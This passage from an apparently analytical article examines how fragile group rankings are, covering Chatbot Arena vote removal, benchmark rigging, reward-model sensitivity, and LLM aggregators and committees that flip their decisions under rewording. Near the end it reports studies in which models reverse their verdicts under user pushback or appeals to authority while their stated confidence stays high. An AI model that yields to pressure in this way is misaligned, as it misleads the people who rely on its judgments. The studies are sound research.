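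The same problem arose when no solution existed. For 97 per cent of the larger matching problems without a super-stable matching, GPT-5.2 correctly reported that there was none. But it never found a valid matching when one existed, so its high score mostly reflected a tendency to report that there was no solution.

### Which test to run first

The organiser should first check whether the preferences determine a result under the intended rule. If they don't, the organiser can ask for what is missing, unless there is already a necessary winner. A perturbation test can't replace this check, because a system that always fills a gap in the same way will look stable. When the indeterminacy study reran 60 open bundle questions with Claude and GPT-OSS, with randomness minimised, neither model identified any of them as open.

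The next step is to apply every rule the stakeholders consider acceptable. It is best to agree on these rules before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each side can argue for the rule that favours its option. If the rules select different options, more accurate ratings may not resolve the difference, and the stakeholders have to decide which rule to use.

Sensitivity to perturbation comes last because it depends on that decision. In the running example, all five people rated every option, but the rules disagree. The group has to choose a rule before it can judge how fragile the result is, because B's win under maximin tolerates fifteen times as much error in everyone's ratings as A's win under the sum.

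## Rankings fitted to thousands of comparisons

Every stakeholder in the running example rated every option, which is impractical when there are dozens of options. On public leaderboards of language models, a visitor instead sees answers from two models and says which is better. To get a ranking from such votes, organisers usually fit a statistical model that gives every option a score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

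The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a score θ_i. The probability that i beats j in a comparison depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

With equal scores, each option has a 50 per cent chance. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Adding the same number to every score does not change these chances, so the organiser fixes one score, for example at zero. The fit then uses maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard lists the options from highest score to lowest.

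Chatbot Arena, a widely used leaderboard of this kind, also lets visitors declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the leaderboard counts every win or loss twice and every tie as one win for each side. Developers use the same formula to train reward models. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Because the network computes the score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

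The rankings in the running example contain 15 comparisons, three from each person. A beats B by 3 to 2 and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 4 to 1. The best-fitting scores are equal for A and B, and 0.85 points lower for C. A and B therefore each have a fitted 70 per cent chance of beating C, although A won 60 per cent of its comparisons with C and B won 80 per cent. The fitted probabilities do match the total number of wins, giving A and B six expected wins each, the same number they actually won.

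A maximum-likelihood fit always reproduces each option's total wins. If every pair meets equally often, it therefore ranks options by total wins, which is the Borda order. On a real leaderboard, some pairs meet far more often than others, so the ranking also depends on the strength of each option's opponents.

### Finding the votes that matter most

Huang and colleagues look for the smallest set of votes whose removal changes the top of the ranking. Like the margin of victory, this is a worst-case measure, but it is based on deleting votes instead of rewriting them. They call a ranking top-k robust at level α if removing up to a share α of the votes can never change which k options rank highest.

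Trying every set of votes is out of the question. A dataset with 57,477 votes has about 1.65 billion pairs of votes, and each pair would require a new fit. Huang and colleagues instead adapt a method by Broderick and co-authors that estimates the effect of removing each vote from a single fit:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes. Among the pairs with one option inside the top k and one outside it, start with the pair whose scores are closest.
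2. For each vote, calculate how fast the gap between the two scores would change if the vote counted slightly less.
3. Sort the votes by this effect, and select those whose removal should do most to close the gap, up to the permitted number.
4. Fit the scores again without the selected votes. If the order of the two options hasn't reversed, go on to the next closest pair.

The second step uses calculus. Let p_n be the fitted probability that the first option in comparison n wins, and let y_n be 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. Let x_n be a list with 1 for the first option, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Removing the vote changes the scores by approximately

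−(XᵀVX)⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

where the rows of X are the lists x_n, and V is a diagonal matrix with entries p_n(1 − p_n). (Huang and colleagues print an extra factor of p_n(1 − p_n) in their version for this case, but it doesn't follow from their general formula.) The term y_n − p_n measures how surprising the result was. A strong option's win over a weak one has little influence because the model already expected it, while an upset has a lot. The matrix accounts for the indirect effects, since a change in one option's score also changes how the fit interprets its other comparisons.

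In the running example, A and B are tied. The approximation predicts that removing one of B's two wins over A would put A ahead of B by 0.28 points. Removing one of C's two wins over A would put A ahead by 0.20, and removing one of B's wins over C would put A ahead by 0.08. An exact refit without one of B's wins over A gives a lead of 0.33, so the approximation somewhat underestimates the lead but is close enough to identify the most influential vote.

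Because the last step is a refit, the method never reports a reversal that doesn't happen. It can miss reversals when several votes have a large effect together but none stands out alone, which statisticians call masking. The numbers below are therefore upper limits, and smaller sets of votes might also have changed the leader. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

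### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues applied the method to seven sets of votes about language models and, for comparison, to basketball and tennis results:

| Data | Judges | Removals that changed the leader | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
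| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The top two models in the Chatbot Arena data were both versions of GPT-4. The paper is inconsistent about which ranked first, but both removed votes were defeats for GPT-4-0125-preview, so it was presumably the runner-up. Each time, it lost to a far weaker model. One voter asked how to make Python code installable and preferred an answer that broke off mid-word. The other, a student, wanted C++ projects for a CV and preferred a list of general AI applications. When Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, it chose the GPT-4 answer each time. This makes the votes unusual but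 not necessarily mistaken, since the student may have liked the other list better.

This aggregation method can rank one option first and another second even when the difference between them is negligible. Lower ranks were just as fragile, since removing three votes changed the top five and removing one vote changed the top ten. All the models in this dataset are old, so the results don't show which model leads today.

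The two GPT-4 versions were nearly tied, which explains much of the fragility, but not all of it. After Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 more votes. After they excluded the second- to fifth-placed models, it required removing 63. They report these as 0.07 and 0.1 per cent of 57,477 votes, but the true shares must be a little higher because that total includes the votes already excluded.

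The MT-bench ranking was much harder to change. Its 58 expert annotators judged answers to 80 questions designed to separate strong models from weak ones, and GPT-4 lost first place to Claude-v1 only after 92 removals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions explain the difference. But MT-bench also includes only six models, which makes near-ties at the top less likely. When a language model replaced the experts as judge, changing the leader still required removing a far larger share of votes than on any of the visitor-judged leaderboards. The questions and the small number of models may therefore matter more than the experts.

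Leaderboards can avoid declaring a winner when the scores are close. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, also publishes a ranking in which one model is below another only if their confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible scores, don't overlap. Several models can then share first place. Small differences in score matter less in this ranking, but removing a few votes can still move a model into or out of the group in first place. Removing 29 votes was enough in the Chatbot Arena data. In Search Arena, removing 25 votes changed the group, whereas changing the leader by score took 61.

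### Whether worst-case removal is a fair test

Votes don't usually disappear in the most damaging combination, so Huang and colleagues also removed 1 per cent of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset. In the Chatbot Arena ranking based on visitors' votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, each of which removed about 575 votes. With 0.1 per cent removed, it stayed first in 97 per cent of trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed first in every trial.

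This is less reassuring than it looks, because removing 1 per cent of votes at random typically shifts a gap by only about a tenth of its standard error, a measure of how much the estimated gap would vary between samples of voters. A leader that loses first place in 23 of 100 such trials is ahead by about 0.07 standard errors, which leaves about a 47 per cent chance that the runner-up is really the better-liked model. The Chatbot Arena result was therefore knife-edge under random error too, and a confidence interval for the gap would have shown this without a search for influential votes.

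Surviving all 100 trials is also weak evidence that a lead is safe. A lead of a quarter of a standard error would survive the removal of a random 1 per cent of the comparisons more than 99 per cent of the time, but the runner-up would still have about a 40 per cent chance of being the better-liked model.

The objection is stronger for very large datasets. Suppose 57,477 people vote between two options, and one wins by 470 votes. The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, yet removing 470 of the winner's votes, or 0.8 per cent of the total, would produce a tie. With 3,355 voters, a lead needs to be about 114 votes, or 3.4 per cent, to reach significance. Huang and colleagues use 1 per cent as their dividing line, so a large dataset is much less likely to meet it than a small one. The tennis data meet it, although removing only six matches changed the leader.

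Their main reply is that the two tests measure different things. A confidence interval measures how much the result would vary if independent voters supplied a new set of votes. Removal measures how far the actual result depends on a few votes, and it doesn't require the votes to be independent. Votes on a leaderboard may not be independent, since one visitor can vote many times and similar visitors may bring similar prompts. If all the influential votes came from one account, the organiser would want to know, and an ordinary confidence interval wouldn't reveal it.

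The method also lets the organiser read the votes that the result depends on, which a flip probability doesn't. But the ranking model doesn't use the content of the prompts, so every vote with the same two models and the same result has the same influence. The two votes that Huang and colleagues print may therefore be interchangeable with others. The organiser also shouldn't simply delete an odd vote that the search finds, because the search covers only votes that hurt the runner-up or help the leader, and the leader may have lost some equally odd votes. Correcting errors on only one side would bias the ranking.

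Worst-case measures matter most when someone is trying to change the result. Min and co-authors, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that adding a few hundred votes, out of 1.7 million, could significantly change the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings.

### Groups of users and rigged benchmarks

A fitted ranking can withstand the removal of many votes and still serve a large group badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example with six language models, a to f. Sixty per cent of users rank them in alphabetical order and 40 per cent in the reverse order. A Bradley–Terry fit ranks them from a to f, so its top three models, a, b and c, are the three that 40 per cent of users rank lowest.

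They then describe a different population of ten equal groups. Again, 60 per cent prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each pair, so the fitted ranking is the same, but now everyone's favourite is among the top three. The Bradley–Terry fit can't distinguish the two populations because it uses only the results for each pair and ignores which votes came from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues detect the problem with a condition called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models on the list. In the two-camp example, 40 per cent of users prefer f to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so the list is not locally stable, and the decision is contested rather than knife-edge.

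The researchers tested the condition in a simulation based on 20 models from LMArena. They created a group of simulated users for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, centred each group on that category's Bradley–Terry ranking, and added Mallows noise. With little noise (φ = 0.1), the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With more noise (φ = 0.5), it failed only for the top five, and at φ = 0.9 it always passed, because the groups were no longer distinct. These failures depend on the simulation's assumption that preferences cluster by type of prompt.

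Two new ranking methods passed at every list length in the simulation. One of them also has a proven guarantee, though it is much weaker than local stability. Both methods have to choose which pairs each user compares, so an organiser can't apply them to existing votes.

Leaderboards can also combine test results instead of votes. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat each test dataset as a voter that ranks the models by their scores. A developer can cheat by training a model on the test data, which moves it up in that dataset's ranking. They ask how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top. This is a form of bribery in which each voter has one fixed price, however far the favoured candidate moves up.

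They compared several aggregation rules on two collections of tests. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need:

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |

On BIG-Bench Hard, the median score and pairwise majority each required 12 tasks. Mean win rate is the share of rivals that a model beats on a dataset, averaged over all the datasets, and it is harder to manipulate. Suppose the leader beats 97 per cent of its rivals on every task and answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, while the cheating developer's model beats half its rivals and answers 50 per cent correctly. If training on a task gives a perfect score, the developer must train on 40 per cent of the tasks to match the leader's average score, but 94 per cent to match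 its win rate, because the leader's win rate is already near the maximum.

Without ties, ranking models by mean win rate gives the Borda order, as would a Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairwise results. Gordienko and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the two-vote result from Chatbot Arena, because they report how hard it is to lift the median model to the top, and the median of 4,507 models starts far behind. Under the same rule, a close runner-up could need very few datasets to reach the top.

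### Near-certain preferences

A fitted model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made, and these predictions can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) traces this sensitivity to preferences with probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of the odds that i beats j equals the difference between their scores. Since θ_i − θ_j = (θ_i − θ_k) + (θ_k − θ_j), log-odds add:

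log-odds(i beats j) = log-odds(i beats k) + log-odds(k beats j)

Suppose people prefer i to k with probability 0.99, and k to j with probability 0.01. The log-odds are 4.6 and −4.6, which cancel, so the model predicts that people prefer i to j with probability 0.5. If the first probability rises to 0.999, its log-odds rise to 6.9, and the prediction for i over j rises to 0.91. A change of 0.9 percentage points in one preference has moved another by 41 points. If the first probability falls to 0.98, the model predicts that people prefer j to i with probability 0.67.

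Writing p_ij for the probability that i beats j, and holding p_kj fixed, the rate of change is

∂p_ij / ∂p_ik = p_ij(1 − p_ij) / (p_ik(1 − p_ik))

At 0.99 and 0.01, this is 0.25 / 0.0099, or about 25. At 0.999 it is about 82, so the prediction rose by more than the initial rate would suggest. The prediction becomes sensitive when two strong preferences nearly cancel, as when i and j both beat k almost every time. A single strong preference doesn't have this effect. If i beats k with probability 0.99 but k and j are evenly matched, the rate is exactly 1.

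This can happen when two good options have been compared only with the same weak one. Suppose i and j have each won 99 of 100 comparisons with k but have never been compared with each other. The fit gives them equal scores. Removing i's only defeat leaves i with no finite best score, because raising its score always improves the fit. The predicted chance that i beats j then rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If i and j had also been compared with each other 100 times and won 50 each, removing the same defeat would raise i's chance only to about 50.5 per cent. An organiser can therefore remove most of this fragility by having people compare the leading options directly.

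Xu and Kankanhalli also calculate how large the sensitive region is. If each combination of p_ik and p_kj is a point in a square, their formula implies that the prediction changes more than twice as fast as p_ik in about 7 per cent of the square, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3 per cent. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real preferences fall near the edges.

To find out, they ran two reward models on 8,552 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave a probability below 0.1 or of at least 0.9 for 57 per cent of the pairs, and of at least 0.99 for 21 per cent. For an older, smaller model from OpenAssistant, the figures were 18 and 2 per cent. So strong preferences are common in some reward models and fairly rare in others. These counts don't show how often two strong preferences nearly cancel,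 so they can't show how many predictions are fragile.

The same data can also produce two reward models that disagree. In an example from Xu and Kankanhalli, the training data imply that i beats k with probability 0.99 and k beats j with probability 0.02. Chance differences in training leave one model with 0.9801 for the first preference and the other with 0.9999. Both fit the data closely, but the first model predicts an even contest between i and j, while the second gives i a 99.5 per cent chance. (The paper prints 96 per cent, which doesn't agree with its own formula.)

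Xu and Kankanhalli then tested whether language models trained on such preferences behave similarly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented choices among a dog, a cat and a bird. In the training data, the first animal beat the second 99 per cent of the time, and no comparisons between the first and the third were included. The researchers varied how often the second beat the third, and asked each trained model 200 times to choose between the first and the third. Comparatively small changes in how often the second beat the third moved the answers from almost always the third to almost always the first. When the first two animals were evenly matched in the data, the answers changed more gradually.

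The results matched the theory only approximately, since some of the large swings occurred where the formula predicts no special sensitivity. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and training difficulties may be responsible. A language model trained on preferences doesn't have to follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the formula can help locate fragile answers but can't replace testing the model.

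Xu and Kankanhalli propose either weakening very strong preferences in the fitted model or asking people to rank three or more options at a time. Weakening the preferences makes predictions more stable, but it also makes the model less certain where certainty is appropriate, such as in refusing a dangerous request. For longer rankings, they use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options, and prove that the probability of a complete ranking has a smaller sensitive region under this model. However, Plackett–Luce gives the same odds as Bradley–Terry for any two options, so a choice between i and j is as sensitive as before when two strong preferences nearly cancel.

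## When a language model does the aggregating

Apart from lotteries and random tie-breaks, every rule described so far gives the same decision for the same profile, but a language model may not. Suppose an organiser gives an assistant the ratings from the running example and asks for the option with the largest total. The assistant recommends A one day and B the next. S1 may have raised her rating of B from 6 to 8, which puts B ahead by 32 to 31. But the recommendation may also have changed because the organiser listed the five people in a different order, or it may have changed even though the organiser ran exactly the same prompt.

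Only the change in S1's rating justifies a new decision. The other two flips are aggregator instability, which is variation in a model's decision when the preferences stay the same and only the wording or the run differs. Runs can differ because a language model picks each word, or part of a word, at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but commercial services can still give different answers.

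When the preferences are numbers and the group has agreed on a rule, a spreadsheet can apply it without this kind of instability. Language models are more useful when people describe their wishes in prose, but then the organiser can't easily check the result.

### Separating the three causes

An organiser can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time:

1. Collect profiles with a wide range of gaps. Compute each winner and gap with an explicit rule, and state that rule in the prompt, since a model may otherwise silently apply another one.
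2. Run the identical prompt many times.
3. Keep the profile and change only the wording, such as the order of the stakeholders, the layout or the phrasing.
4. Return to the original wording and change only the preferences, in small steps.
5. Compare the flip rates at small and large gaps.

The repeated runs are necessary because any comparison between two wordings also contains variation between runs. Suppose there are two options, and a model picks A with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). One run of each wording disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-wording figures from this leaves

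(p − q)²

If a model picks A with probability 0.9 under the original wording and 0.6 under a new one, two runs with the same wording disagree 33 per cent of the time on average, and two runs with different wordings disagree 42 per cent of the time. The difference is only nine percentage points, although the new wording cut A's chance by 30. Running each wording many times and comparing how often the model picks A is therefore better than counting flips between single runs.

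Changing a preference also changes the text of the prompt, so the fourth step needs a control. Raising S1's rating of B from 6 to 8 should change the decision. The control is to raise her rating of C from 2 to 4, which also alters a single digit but should not change the decision. If the model switches to B equally often after both edits, it is reacting to the altered text rather than to the preferences.

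Comparing flip rates at small and large gaps shows whether the model's instability resembles random errors in the ratings, which rarely flip a decision with a large gap. If a model flips equally often at small and large gaps, a clear lead does not make its decision more stable.

Where a model's probabilities are available, they also help show how much a change in wording affected it. *Framing Matters* (2026) separates flips in which the probabilities of two options shift by at least 15 percentage points from flips with smaller shifts. A model that goes from 52 to 48 per cent for A flips because it was nearly undecided, whereas a drop from 90 to 60 per cent reflects a much larger effect of the wording but doesn't change the model's choice.

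Du ran part of such a test on 250 profiles for which the sum and maximin select different options. Each model received each profile's ratings four times, twice in an identical abstract prompt, once as a choice of restaurant and once as a travel choice. The repeated abstract prompt gives a baseline for measuring the effect of the restaurant and travel wordings. But Du did not change the ratings within a profile, and the prompts named no rule, so there was no correct winner to compare with the model's choice.

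A model can flip a decision by miscalculating, even when the prompt states the rule. In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) told four small models which rule to apply to 1,000 invented groups of two to eight people rating five to 50 items. Accuracy began to fall above 100 ratings and also depended on whether the prompt listed the ratings by person or by item. Replacing anonymous items with film titles made no difference. The newer models in Du's audit made no such errors, but each profile in that audit contained only ten ratings.

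### Committees that deliberate

Some developers try to make automated decisions more reliable by having several models discuss a question before deciding. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested whether discussion reduces or magnifies the effect of irrelevant differences. Committees of five agents, each a language model with its own instructions, deliberated for 20 rounds on 12 policy scenarios. The scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each had three options. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated its preferences among the options as numbers.

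To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on their own hardware with all randomness removed, so that exact reruns gave the same output. They gave the committee 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rephrasings and nine with different formatting. They checked by hand that every version kept the same facts, numbers and options.

The committees' preferences still drifted apart over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Shimao and colleagues measure a scenario's fragility as one minus the share of versions that produce the most common recommendation. At a fragility of 0.6, for example, the most common recommendation appears in eight of the 20 versions. Fragility was especially high in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate. Since the reruns were identical, wording alone must have caused these flips.

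When the agents instead judged each case once and independently, fragility was often lower, especially in the scenarios where it had been high, though it didn't always fall. Some sensitivity to wording is therefore present before the agents deliberate, and deliberation tends to increase it.

Wang and colleagues proved an error bound for a single round of pooling, but it doesn't extend to repeated deliberation, because in each new round the agents read one another's altered answers from the round before.

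Shimao and colleagues also ran committees on commercial services at temperature 0, repeating the same prompt about 20 times. For each round, they averaged the five agents' preferences and measured the distance D(t) between the averages from different runs. Their divergence index is the slope of log D(t) from round 3 to round 20, so an index of λ means the distance grows by a factor of about e^λ per round. The next table gives the results for one health scenario. The last column converts the index into total growth over those 17 rounds.

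| Committee | Divergence index | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, with roles | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Roles such as chair or welfare advocate increased divergence when all agents ran the same model, but reduced it when they ran different ones. The single-model committees used GPT-4.1-mini throughout, while the mixed ones included larger models from several companies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models. The index measures how fast runs separate, not how far apart they end up or how often the recommendation changes, so a committee with a low index can still flip its recommendation if the options are nearly tied.

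The agents' memory of the discussion contributes to the divergence. Each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments. Cutting this to three lowered the index in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered the index in both scenarios tested. Removing the chair's role of synthesising the discussion also reduced divergence in all five scenarios tested, though the evidence was strong in only two.

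These committees formed their own preferences from the scenario and had no stakeholder preferences to combine, so there was no explicit rule for calculating a gap. A fragile scenario may have been one where two options were about equally good.

### One model scoring for several stakeholders

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models score travel plans when one itinerary has to suit people with different budgets, interests and physical needs. The researchers wrote 60 plans for groups of two, three, five or eight travellers, at three levels of quality, and had three models score them. They also made 55 versions of each plan that changed only the presentation, such as the order of travellers, and had each model score the unchanged plan five times. All runs used temperature 0.

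The table shows the variance of the scores for medium- and high-quality plans, averaged over the three models:

| Travellers | Across reruns | Across presentations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 1.10 | 2.6 |

With eight travellers, changing the presentation caused 2.6 times as much variance as rerunning the model, and the ratio was about the same with two. The variance itself nearly doubled between two travellers and eight, with a peak at five. Low-quality plans showed the opposite trend, perhaps because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale. The ratio also differed greatly between models. Gemini-3-Flash gave identical scores on every rerun, so all its variation came from presentation. For the other two models, the ratio with eight travellers ranged from 1.0 to 2.5.

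A variance of 1.10 is a standard deviation of about one point on a ten-point scale. If the scores of two plans vary independently by this much and the better plan is ahead by one point on average, the worse plan will outscore it about a quarter of the time. Scores for individual plans can vary more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored one plan for three travellers between 3.5 and 8.3 when only the order in which the text discussed the travellers changed.

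Zheng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to unstable weights. A model that gives one overall score has to estimate how satisfied each traveller would be and assign each traveller a weight. The score is Σ w_i u_i, where w_i is traveller i's weight and u_i is that traveller's satisfaction. If three travellers' satisfaction is 4, 9 and 8, the plan scores 7 with equal weights, but moving a tenth of the total weight from the first traveller to the second raises the score to 7.5. If all three were equally satisfied, shifting the weights would not change the score, so unstable weights affect it most when a plan suits some travellers much better than others.

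The researchers had Gemini state its weights and satisfaction estimates separately to measure the drift. The weights varied more as the group grew, but their drift explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variance in scores, so most of the instability must have come from the satisfaction estimates.

In the running example, A averages 6.2 and B 6.0 with equal weights, and moving 2.5 percentage points of weight from S1 to S3 produces a tie. In groups of five, Gemini's weights typically varied by about 7 per cent of their size, or 1.3 percentage points for a weight of 20 per cent. According to Zheng and colleagues' formula for the effect of drift, drift of this size would put B ahead of A about 2 per cent of the time, assuming it is normally distributed and both options get the same weights. Random errors of one point in each rating would do so 38 per cent of the time, as calculated earlier.

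Their remedy is to fix the weights before the model sees any plan, so that the way a plan is presented can't change them. A program uses each traveller's requirements to estimate how hard that person is to satisfy, and gives more weight to the harder cases. A separate evaluation then estimates each traveller's satisfaction, and a formula combines the results.

With Gemini and eight travellers, most of this remedy's benefit came from estimating each traveller's satisfaction separately. The variance across presentations was 1.57 when the model gave one overall score, 0.96 when it estimated each traveller's satisfaction separately but still chose the weights, and 0.75 when the weights were fixed in advance. Equal weights gave a similar variance, 0.72. With two travellers, separate estimates gave no improvement.

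Fixing the weights makes the rule explicit, but somebody still has to justify it. In the paper's example, a traveller with four strict requirements receives 67 per cent of the weight and one with none receives 9 per cent. Travellers who understood the formula could gain influence by presenting wishes as requirements. A decision that is close under the fixed weights also remains knife-edge, because small errors in people's preferences as entered can still flip it.

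### Deliberation compared with averaging

A formula can also replace discussion among the agents. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated an outpatient clinic in which three agents played an intake officer, a provider and a scheduler. Each agent rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime from 1 to 9. In two versions, the agents revised their ratings over three rounds, seeing only each other's ratings in one version and both ratings and arguments in the other. In a third version, a formula moved every rating 35 per cent of the way towards the group average in each round.

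The researchers then checked whether each agent still gave more weight than its colleagues to the concern associated with its role. With three agents and four sets of clinic conditions, there were 12 such comparisons:

| Stage or method | Difference kept | Unclear | Difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchange of numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Exchange of arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
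| Averaging formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula was certain to preserve the order of the ratings, since it moves them all towards their average by the same fraction. Deliberation lost a notable amount, even though every prompt repeated the agent's role.

Deliberation also weakened the agents' response to facts that should have mattered. When the researchers raised the clinic's average waiting time, the agents initially rated waiting 0.59 points more important. The increase was 0.29 points after they exchanged numbers and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments. The averaging formula would have kept the full increase in the group average. The agents may have been reacting mostly to one another. From the second round on, 96 per cent of the valid responses in the argument version cited another agent's argument, but only 9 per cent of responses in the long-wait condition cited the waiting time.

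Shimao and colleagues' committees became more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. Boresta and colleagues' agents became less sensitive to relevant facts. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't establish that the same committee would show both effects. But a committee's members can agree without taking account of the evidence or the people the committee represents.

The uncertainty in the weights was large enough to affect the clinic's schedule. Boresta and colleagues compared the schedule that was best under the average weights with the one that had the best worst-case result over the range of plausible weights. The two differed in 10 of 16 comparisons. A schedule that is best under every weighting in the range also has the best worst case, so, ties aside, some weighting in the range would have changed the best schedule in at least those 10 comparisons. The range is generous,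 though, because it includes combinations of weights that no agent reported.

A second experiment more directly separated the effect of rerunning a question from the effect of changing how it was presented. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between two ways of running an emergency department, one with shorter waits and the other with fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. When the researchers repeated a question with the options in the same order, the agents made the same choice 75 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the role and the model. When they reversed the order, the agents chose the same option for only 19 to 61 per cent of the pairs. If order had no effect, the two ranges should have been similar. The ranges come from different sets of pairs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

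In five extra pairs, one option was better on both counts. The larger model always chose it, whichever option came first, but it was still sensitive to order when each option had an advantage. The smaller model chose the worse option in six of 30 trials, always when the better one came second. This is some evidence that a clear enough difference can overcome the effect of presentation order, at least in a more capable model.

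### Predicting which decisions are unstable

If organisers could spot unstable decisions in advance, they could save the full test for those. One candidate is disagreement across repeated runs, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, examined. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. Four models, all older than those in Du's audit, decided who was at fault, before and after changes to the story or the instructions:

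| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits to the story | 7.5% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions in a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

(When the models received no instructions, another model had to infer a verdict from their free-form advice, so part of the 55 per cent may come from that step.)

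Three identical runs disagreed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits mostly had no more effect than rerunning the prompt. For GPT-4.1, however, the edits flipped 7.3 per cent of verdicts, while its three identical runs disagreed in only 3.9 per cent of cases. The true difference is probably larger, because three runs have more chances to disagree than two.

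To test whether reruns predict flips, the researchers ran 200 dilemmas 15 times each. They measured disagreement among 14 of the runs with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if the runs are spread evenly over all five possible verdicts. They counted how often the verdict from the remaining run flipped after a change to the story. The correlation between disagreement and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, though the paper's abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71. Their fitted models predicted that 15 to 25 per cent of verdicts would flip at an entropy of 0.05, and 35 to 55 per cent at 0.4.

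Part of this relationship would appear even if the story never changed. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, so two identical runs would disagree about 45 per cent of the time. The predicted flip rate is no higher than that. At an entropy of 0.05, the runs are almost unanimous and reruns alone would cause very few flips, so the flip rate of 15 to 25 per cent must come mostly from the changes to the story. Disagreement across runs is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a decision would stay the same if the story were reworded.

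Reruns at temperature 0 may give no warning that a decision is fragile. Gemini's travel scores never changed between reruns but varied considerably with presentation, and Shimao and colleagues' deterministic committees flipped even though their reruns were identical. To get a warning from reruns, organisers have to allow some randomness (van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a temperature of 0.4) or also vary the wording.

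A model's stated confidence seems to be a poorer guide. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini pick the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Only 1 per cent of the verdicts changed on an identical rerun, and none changed when they neutrally asked the model to reconsider. But when they argued for the answer the model had rejected, 49 per cent reversed, and 74 per cent reversed when the challenge cited experts who disagreed. When they chose which answer to argue for without regard to the original verdict, 19 per cent reversed.

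All the confidence scores were between 70 and 100, so discarding verdicts with scores below 70 would not have removed any that later reversed. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports a similar result for models that faced opposing answers. In pairs of one answer that flipped and one that didn't, the model was initially less confident in the one that flipped only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

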